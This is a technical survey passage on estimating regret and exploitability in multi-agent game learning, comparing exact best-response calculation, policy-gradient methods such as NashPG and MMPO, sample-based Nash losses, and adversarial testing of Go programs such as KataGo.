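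Checking one frozen profile takes far fewer runs. If each seller always charges one price, the check only needs to simulate the profile itself and 27 deviations by a single seller. About 4 million runs would then determine every regret to within 0.01. For whole games, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues reduce the number of runs by sampling in rounds and no longer sampling a payoff once its estimate is accurate enough to determine which profiles are equilibria.

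Unlike a trained tester, these methods can also show that regret is small. Their guarantee covers only the listed strategies, however.

### Exact calculation and discretised actions

If the other players' policies are fixed and the rules of the game are known, a program can compute a best response exactly by working backwards. It starts with the last decisions, picks the most valuable action in each, and uses the resulting values to solve the decisions before them. When information is hidden, the program must choose one action for each information state, which is a group of situations the player cannot tell apart.

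Both steps need a finite list of actions. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) reduced no-limit poker to at most nine actions per decision. It measured exploitability in a shortened version of the game where both players always had 20,000 dollars and the first four shared cards were always the same. The result applies to that case, but it does not put an upper limit on the policy's losses against an opponent who bets other amounts or when the shared cards are different.

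A grid of actions can still give an upper bound on regret if we know the most that an off-grid action could add to the best grid action's gain. In the pricing game, suppose both sellers charge 6 and we test only whole-number prices. The best deviations are 4 and 5, which each gain 4. A seller's profit falls by twice the squared distance from its best response, and no price is more than 0.5 from a whole number, so the best whole-number price earns at most 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 less than the best response. The true regret is therefore between 4 and 4.5, and here it equals 4.5.

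The error of a grid search can sometimes be bounded even when payoffs are not smooth. In a single-item auction where the winner pays its own bid, a bidder's payoff jumps when its bid passes a rival's. But rounding a bid up to the next grid point never turns a win into a loss and reduces the bidder's payoff by at most one grid step. A tester that finds the exact best bid on a grid with steps of 0.1 therefore underestimates the best possible payoff by at most 0.1.

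### Seven learning algorithms compared exactly

Researchers long lacked exact measurements in games large enough to need neural networks. Most measured exploitability in Leduc poker, which has 936 information states, or played their programs against each other. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) provides fast, exact exploitability calculations for five two-player zero-sum games with between 6 million and 27 million information states. The games are a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

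Their program represents a policy by the probability of each sequence of a player's own actions. Against a fixed opponent, the expected payoff is linear in these probabilities, so working backwards is fast. This representation is about 1,000 times smaller than the full game tree, and one exploitability calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

They used it to compare seven algorithms. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD). These adjust a policy towards actions that bring higher rewards, while limiting the size of each change and encouraging some randomness. The other four came from game theory: neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, ESCHER (based on counterfactual regret minimisation) and R-NaD, which adds a penalty to the rewards to stop the policies cycling.

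Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three seeds each for every combination of game and algorithm, 5,250 runs in total. They then reran the five best settings for each combination with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. The second stage matters because choosing the best of 50 settings also selects for lucky seeds. Every run had 10 million training steps.

None of the four game-theoretic algorithms outperformed the policy-gradient methods, although neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD sometimes matched them or came close. PSRO did especially badly. Payoffs run from −1 to 1, and an exploitability of 1 means a best response always wins. In the four board games, PSRO's median exploitability over the 50 settings was between 0.99 and 1, and the best tenth of settings only reached between 0.72 and 0.80. Training each best response 20 times longer made the results worse, probably because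 it left time for fewer rounds. In one game, several PSRO settings found an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not with others, so a single run would have been misleading.

The better networks were also far from equilibrium. MMD's exploitability, measured with a learned tester, was about 0.14 in hidden-move tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one version of hidden-move Hex. Discounted counterfactual regret minimisation, which stores a separate policy for every information state, reached about 0.0004 and 0.001 in these games after 512 iterations. Fictitious play with exact best responses was still about 200 times as exploitable as this method.

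Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier papers may have made policy-gradient methods look weak by using poor settings. The best results came with a reward for randomness of 0.05 to 0.2, whereas popular software libraries default to between 0 and 0.01.

The comparison is careful but narrow. Four of the five games are similar, and it tests only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, although dozens of variants exist. Preliminary runs suggested that all seven algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps, so longer training might change the ranking. The results also cover only two-player zero-sum games, not markets.

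### Strong Go programs with high regret

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained an opponent solely to beat it, much as in the procedure above. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateur players could beat this opponent, which took about 14% as much computation to train as KataGo.

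If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, each side averages 0.5 when KataGo plays itself. An opponent that wins 97% of the time therefore gains 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. This weakness did not show in KataGo's record against professionals, because none of them had found it.

More search during play made KataGo harder to beat, but the opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. A search of that size can take over an hour on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues interpret the earlier result of Timbers and colleagues as a 90% win rate against the AlphaZero network without search and 65% when it searched 800 positions.

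An earlier stage of the project shows why each repaired policy needs a new test. The first opponent beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9% of games. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that removed the weakness this opponent exploited, and it lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. A new opponent trained against the repaired program exploited a different weakness and won all 1,048 games against the network without search.

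*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of making Go programs harder to exploit. The table compares the win rates of opponents known before each test with those of opponents trained against the defended program.

| Defence | Earlier opponents | Newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on positions that show the known weakness | 0% | 92% |
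| Nine rounds of finding a weakness and training against it | A few percent | 81% |
| A transformer network instead of a convolutional one | 2.5% | 78% |

The defences can't be ranked from these rows because the programs searched different numbers of positions in the tests. But in each case, the defence would have looked successful if it had been tested only against the old opponents. The new opponents in the first two rows needed only 8% and less than 5% of the computation used for the defended programs.

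The defences did make exploitation harder. The opponent in the second row won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Finding weaknesses also took much more computation than correcting them. In the nine-round defence, training the opponents took 18 times as much as training the program against them.

Both Go papers suggest that PSRO or R-NaD might produce policies harder to exploit than KataGo's. The measurements by Rudolph and colleagues offer little support for this, at least for the original PSRO in smaller games.

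A trained tester can also miss weaknesses in situations that rarely arise from the normal start of a game. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for a varied set of situations in which a policy plays badly. It needs neither gradients nor a newly trained opponent, so it adds little computation to the test. It is especially useful when a policy is supposed to work in every state.

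### What a low epsilon leaves open

Suppose that the tests are exact and find a very small regret. The players' payoffs can still be far from those of any equilibrium, as Murphy warns. A game with two actions per player shows how far:

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 always earns more from C than from D, and player 1's best response to C is A. The only equilibrium is therefore (A, C), where both earn 100. At (B, D) both earn 1. Player 1 would lose by switching to A, and player 2 would gain only 1 by switching to C. The largest regret at (B, D) is therefore 1, or 1% of the payoff range, even though each player earns 99 less than in equilibrium. If player 2 earned 1.001 instead of 2 at (B, C), the largest regret would fall to 0.001, but both players would still earn only 1 at (B, D).

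Testing against fixed opponents cannot reveal this problem, because player 1 can raise its payoff from 1 to 100 only after player 2 has switched to C. It also helps to let the players take turns switching to their best responses for a few rounds. If a profile with low regret soon leads to very different payoffs, its small epsilon is a poor measure of its stability.

Exact equilibria can also differ in value. In the earlier two-player game with actions A and B, each player earns 1 in one equilibrium and only 0.1 in another. A report should therefore give each player's payoff alongside the regrets.

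Policies from separate training runs may also perform poorly when they play in the same game, as Bakhtin and colleagues found in seven-player Diplomacy. To detect this, researchers can combine policies from different runs in one game and compare their payoffs with those of policies trained together.

Two-player zero-sum games do not have these problems. All their equilibria give the same payoffs, and any equilibrium policy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of the other. Low exploitability also limits how much a player can lose, whatever the opponent does. It gives no such protection in the pricing game, where a seller that charges the equilibrium price of 4 earns 32 if its rival does the same, but only 16 if the rival charges nothing.

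### Signs of false success

Stable rewards are weak evidence of an equilibrium. In self-play, a Go program wins half its games however well it plays. In matching pennies, two policies can spiral away from the equilibrium while their average payoffs over each loop stay near 1/2. Comparing policies saved at different times would reveal this movement, and measuring their regret would show whether it is falling.

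A falling training loss does not show that a policy is close to equilibrium, because a network can predict its training data well and still be wrong about situations that a tester would seek out. Against an opponent trained to exploit it, the Go program KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the opponent captured a large group of its stones. A gain computed from a learned value function can be wrong in the same way, so the final test should use payoffs from the game itself.

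The most useful warning sign that a test underestimates regret is a gain that keeps growing with the tester's budget. Suppose a tester gains 0.02 after 1 million steps, 0.05 after 10 million and 0.09 after 100 million. The regret is at least 0.09, up to sampling error, and the tester would probably gain more in a longer test. Reporting all three gains is much more informative than reporting an epsilon of 0.02 from the shortest test.

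When the gain stops growing, the tester may have found a best response, or it may be stuck. Tseng and colleagues trained one opponent from an early starting point against their nine-round program. It stopped improving at a 4% win rate when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. Another opponent, which had learned alongside the program through all nine rounds, won 42% of games even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move.

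## When to use gradient-based learning instead

Black-box search learns from payoffs alone, but so does most gradient-based learning in games. A policy gradient needs no formula for the simulator, because it differentiates only the policy network. If $R$ is a player's total payoff in one play of the game and $\pi_\theta$ is its policy with weights $\theta$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

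A policy gradient takes $R$ from the simulator and computes its other terms from the network. The derivation is the same as for the pseudo-gradient, with random actions in place of random weights. A policy gradient varies individual actions and can credit each one with the rewards that followed it, whereas an evolution strategy changes every weight at once and records only the total reward at the end.

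Plain policy gradients are a form of simultaneous ascent, so they can circle an equilibrium without reaching it. Much of the recent work on them is about preventing this.

### Policy gradients with a moving reference

One remedy is to penalise each player for moving away from a reference policy $\rho_i$, often called a magnet. Player $i$ then maximises

$$U_i(\pi) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \rho_i).$$

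In two-player zero-sum games, the penalised game has a single solution, and suitable learning rules reach it without cycling. This solution is usually not an equilibrium of the original game, because the penalty pulls it towards the reference. The next step is therefore to make the solution the new reference and solve again.

One example is matching pennies with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a reference in which player 1 shows heads 60% of the time and player 2 shows heads 50% of the time. In the solution of the penalised game, player 1 shows heads 51.4% of the time and player 2 46.5%. The distance from the equilibrium drops from 0.1 to 0.038, and after five rounds it is below 0.001.

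*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that in two-player zero-sum sequential games, every exact round brings the strategy profile strictly closer to equilibrium, and that the profile converges to an equilibrium. The proof assumes the game has an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. Many card games have no such equilibrium, because some actions, such as folding an unbeatable hand, should never be played.

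The practical method, NashPG, adds the penalty to PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and updates the reference after a fixed number of steps. It takes only about 20 more lines of code than ordinary PPO, but the convergence proof no longer applies.

Yu and colleagues tested NashPG on seven two-player zero-sum games. Four, including hidden-move tic-tac-toe and Hex, were small enough to compute exploitability exactly. In the published plots for these four, NashPG's exploitability was comparable to or lower than that of PSRO, neural fictitious self-play, R-NaD and MMD, which keeps its reference fixed. For the three larger games, the researchers used trained test opponents and head-to-head matches. NashPG beat MMD by 0.111 per game in no-limit poker, but its leads of 0.008 in liar's dice and 0.004 in Battleship were within one standard deviation of zero.

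They also replaced R-NaD's update rule with PPO, which sometimes hurt performance in the small poker games but improved it greatly in the larger games. Much of that improvement seems to come from using a mature optimiser, which is consistent with the exact measurements by Rudolph and colleagues.

### Continuous actions and a poker test

NashPG's networks choose from a list of actions. *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians for Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) extended the approach to continuous actions. At each decision, its network (MMPO) outputs several normal distributions and a probability for each. The player picks a distribution according to these probabilities and draws an action from it. Training adjusts the probabilities, means and spreads together, with a penalty for moving away from the reference.

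The theorems cover only a single normal distribution, not the mixture. In zero-sum games where each player's payoff is concave in its own action, exact rounds converge to a profile whose exploitability is at most

$$\tfrac12 (M_1 + M_2)\,\sigma_{\min}^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest permitted spread and $M_i$ bounds the curvature of the payoff in player $i$'s action. With $M_1 = M_2 = 2$ and $\sigma_{\min} = 0.1$, this is 0.02. Such games have deterministic equilibria, so the theorem says nothing about the games that need a mixture.

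In three simple games of this general kind, gradient estimates from samples reduced exploitability to about 0.01 without a neural network. One harder test has an equilibrium that plays −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. Two distributions should be enough to represent it, but if both start above 1, neither is likely to reach −1, and MMPO needed three to succeed reliably.

In the main comparison on sequential games, MMPO matched or beat PSRO's final policies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples, although PSRO could get closer to equilibrium with longer training. Only the smallest of these games had exact measurements. In some versions of Colonel Blotto, measured exploitability was negative because the trained tester earned less than the policy it was supposed to beat.

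The largest test was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. After four days of self-play on one graphics processor, MMPO won 13.5 ± 36.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Slumbot over 900,000 hands. This is a draw within the margin of error, and a good result for a network that uses no search during play, but it is weak evidence about exploitability. Kubíček and colleagues also report a "local best response value" of −1,623. If this is the tester's winnings, as the term suggests, the tester lost and the lower bound on regret is uninformative. If it is the network's winnings, as the plot's caption suggests, the network lost more than twice what it would have lost by folding every hand.

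Earlier training runs had kept improving against their own past versions but got worse against Slumbot, because self-play had stopped exploring some bets and the network's replies to those bets had deteriorated.

### Losses that samples can estimate

Regret is awkward to estimate from samples because it contains a maximum. In matching pennies, the best reply to a single sampled move always wins, so a naive estimate of regret averages 1/2 even at the equilibrium. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) uses a loss without a maximum. If a player uses all its actions in equilibrium, those actions must have the same expected payoff, so the loss sums the squared differences between each action's expected payoff and the average over that player's actions.

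Suppose player 2 shows heads 60% of the time. Player 1 earns 0.6 from heads and 0.4 from tails. These differ from their average by 0.1 and −0.1, so player 1's part of the loss, the sum of the squared differences, is 0.02. A single sampled coin gives differences of 0.5 and −0.5, whose squares always sum to 0.5. Drawing two coins independently and summing the products of their corresponding differences removes this bias. The result is 0.5 if the coins match, which happens 52% of the time, and −0.5 otherwise, so its average is exactly 0.02.

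The loss also bounds player 1's regret, which is at most $\sqrt{2 \times 0.02} = 0.2$. Player 1's regret would be 0.2 if they always showed tails.

Deterministic equilibria need an adjustment because their unused actions may earn less than the actions played. Gemp and colleagues add a bonus for randomness, weighted by $\tau$, which makes every action's probability positive. This adds $\tau \ln(\prod_i m_i)$ to the bound on regret, where $m_i$ is player $i$'s number of actions. For three sellers with ten prices each and $\tau = 0.01$, this term is 0.069 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

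The method works for one-shot games with any number of players and any payoffs, provided each player's actions can be listed. For five players with ten actions each, estimating the loss once takes 100 payoff queries, while computing it exactly takes 500,000. In plots for four games, gradient descent on the loss was competitive with established methods. In Colonel Blotto, it slowed down at saddle points, where the loss is flat but not minimal, and ended with low but nonzero exploitability.

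Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the global minimum. The proof of global convergence applies to a black-box search that divides the strategy space into ever smaller cells, and it requires all equilibria of the adjusted game to be isolated. The convergence bound also shrinks extremely slowly. For three players with ten actions each, the shrinking part is proportional to about $T^{-1/34}$ after $T$ evaluations, so halving it takes roughly 17 billion times as many evaluations.

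Multiplying two noisy estimates also makes the loss noisy. Meng and colleagues introduced the Nash Advantage Loss in 2025 to reduce this noise (Zhuang, Meng and colleagues, 2025, *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*). This loss needs only one estimate, and its gradient is zero exactly when all of a player's actions earn the same payoff, including the bonus for randomness. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities, the gradient is the slope of each player's own payoff with the bonus included. Following it is therefore simultaneous ascent, and the players may still cycle in general games if the bonus is small.

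### Too many actions to list

Zhuang and colleagues apply the Nash Advantage Loss to zero-sum games in which an attacker picks a route through a city and defenders pick roads to guard. There are too many routes to list, so a network chooses one junction at a time, and a route's probability is the product of the probabilities of its turns. Zhuang and colleagues prove that this tree representation has the same stationary points as the original loss, but not that training reaches an equilibrium.

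A second change stops the policy from settling too early on one route. The program draws an action, excludes it, and draws another to learn from. This multiplies the expected update for each action by one minus its current probability. It also makes the estimate biased, contrary to the paper's claim, although the update is still zero when all actions earn the same reward.

On a map with 16 junctions, the two sides' summed regret ranged from 0.028 to 0.302 across 27 settings, so tuning matters a lot. On maps with 64 junctions, the tree method reached about the same regret as the original loss, but faster, and both did much better than PSRO.

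The only results for a map with 10,000 junctions are win rates. Against the trained defender, the trained attacker won 75.0% of 1,000 games and an attacker choosing at random won 72.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Every attacker won at least 98.9% of games against the other defenders. Training clearly helped the defender, but there is little sign that it helped the attacker.

### Large populations with a shared reward

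Special structure in a game can make learning much easier. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026), one coordinator and $n$ identical agents share a reward, but the coordinator observes only $k$ agents at a time. The method fixes the agents' policy and trains the coordinator on random samples of $k$ agents. It then fixes the coordinator's policy and trains the agents' common policy. It accepts a new policy only if the estimated shared value rises by more than a set tolerance. Since that value has an upper limit, the improvements must eventually stop.

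Anand and Karmarkar prove that the result is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with epsilon roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so observing four times as many agents roughly halves the error. But the constants are large. In their simulated warehouse with 1,000 robots, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $k = 50$, the bound is about 76 times the range of total payoffs. Rewards generally rise with $k$ in the simulations, which do not measure exploitability. The approach does not suit competing sellers, because they have no shared reward to improve.

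### Direct comparisons with black-box search

These works provide almost no direct evidence on whether gradient-based learning outperforms black-box search. NashPG is compared only with reinforcement learning methods, and the route-choosing method only with PSRO and the original loss. The experiments with the sample-based loss do not compare gradient descent with the black-box search that has the guarantee, and the warehouse study has no black-box baseline.

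Kubíček and colleagues come closest to comparing gradient-based learning with black-box optimisation. They compare MMPO with randomised policy networks, which Martin and Sandholm originally trained with pseudo-gradients. But their listed settings don't include a perturbation size, so it is unclear whether their version of these networks also used pseudo-gradients. They report the results only as curves for one-shot games.

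DiffNash, which uses only payoffs, and NePPO, which combines perturbation with reinforcement learning, each beat gradient-based methods in some games. These earlier results don't settle the question either, because the methods compared also differed in other ways.

### What should decide the choice

**Access to gradients.** If the simulator's equations are smooth and its code supports automatic differentiation, one backward pass computes the gradient of a payoff with respect to every parameter, usually with a few times the computation of a single run. Otherwise, a policy gradient requires a policy that randomises and whose action probabilities can be computed. A hand-written pricing rule with five settings may meet neither requirement, but a black-box search can still tune it.

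**Jumps in payoffs.** Jumps make backpropagation through the simulator unreliable, but policy gradients can still be used. If a bidder randomises by adding normal noise to its bid, the policy gradient has the same average as the pseudo-gradient from perturbing the bid directly. It can therefore reflect a jump in the same way, with the same bias in the best bid.

A rough way to choose between black-box optimisation and policy gradients is to compare the number of weights with the number of random actions in one play. If a network has 1,400 weights and makes ten bids, perturbing the weights takes roughly 130 times as many runs as perturbing the bids for the same accuracy. If it takes 10,000 actions and receives a single payoff at the end, perturbing the weights takes about a seventh as many runs as perturbing the actions. These figures leave out other sources of noise. Discounting and learned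 value estimates also help policy gradients in long games, by crediting each action mainly with the rewards soon after it.

The convergence proofs behind NashPG and MMPO are for two-player zero-sum games. With more players or general payoffs, the penalised game can have several solutions, and moving the reference policy may not lead to an equilibrium. Minimising regret directly is still a sensible goal, because regret is zero only at equilibria, but each extra player requires another search for deviations. Policy gradients and joint perturbation don't need these extra searches, because they use the same runs for every player.

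NashPG used 250,000 updates in most of its games. If each simulation takes an hour, even one simulation per update would take over 28 years.

### Three cases

In an auction with 20 bidders who each bid once, payoffs are general-sum and jump when a bid passes a rival's, but a graphics card can simulate millions of simple auctions per second. Pseudo-gradient ascent is a good first choice, with one shared network if the bidders are interchangeable and joint perturbation if they aren't. It has worked on auctions of this kind, whereas none of the gradient-based methods above has published auction results. The sample-based loss is a poor fit because each strategy is a whole bidding rule, and with ten possible values and 100 possible bids there are $100^{10}$ rules. If the auction has many rounds, policy gradients become more attractive because they can learn from the outcome of each round.

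Black-box search is least suitable for a two-player card game that is zero-sum, has a fast simulator, and requires randomising over many decisions to play well. If a policy table fits in memory, counterfactual regret minimisation is the better choice, as it came far closer to equilibrium than MMD in hidden-move tic-tac-toe. Regularised policy gradients are the natural choice for larger games. An evolution strategy would reduce each hand to one number, losing the information about which bet won or lost the money, and would have to tune far more network weights than a hand has decisions. Black-box methods can still be used afterwards to test the trained policy independently.

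Black-box search is most suitable when the network simulator is slow. Suppose two competing operators each choose four settings, a run takes an hour, and there is time for 300 runs. A Gaussian process can easily handle eight variables, and Picheny and colleagues needed fewer than 100 evaluations for a game of that size, although each player chose from a short list. The model can use every run to estimate both operators' regrets, and it needs neither gradients nor zero-sum payoffs. Some of the 300 runs should test whether either operator could gain by deviating from the final settings.

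This advantage disappears if each operator needs a large neural network that reacts to traffic from moment to moment, because 300 runs are too few to train one by either approach. A reasonable compromise is to train several policies with policy gradients on a fast, approximate simulator, then use the slow simulator to measure how they perform against each other. Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling can select which pairs of policies to simulate.
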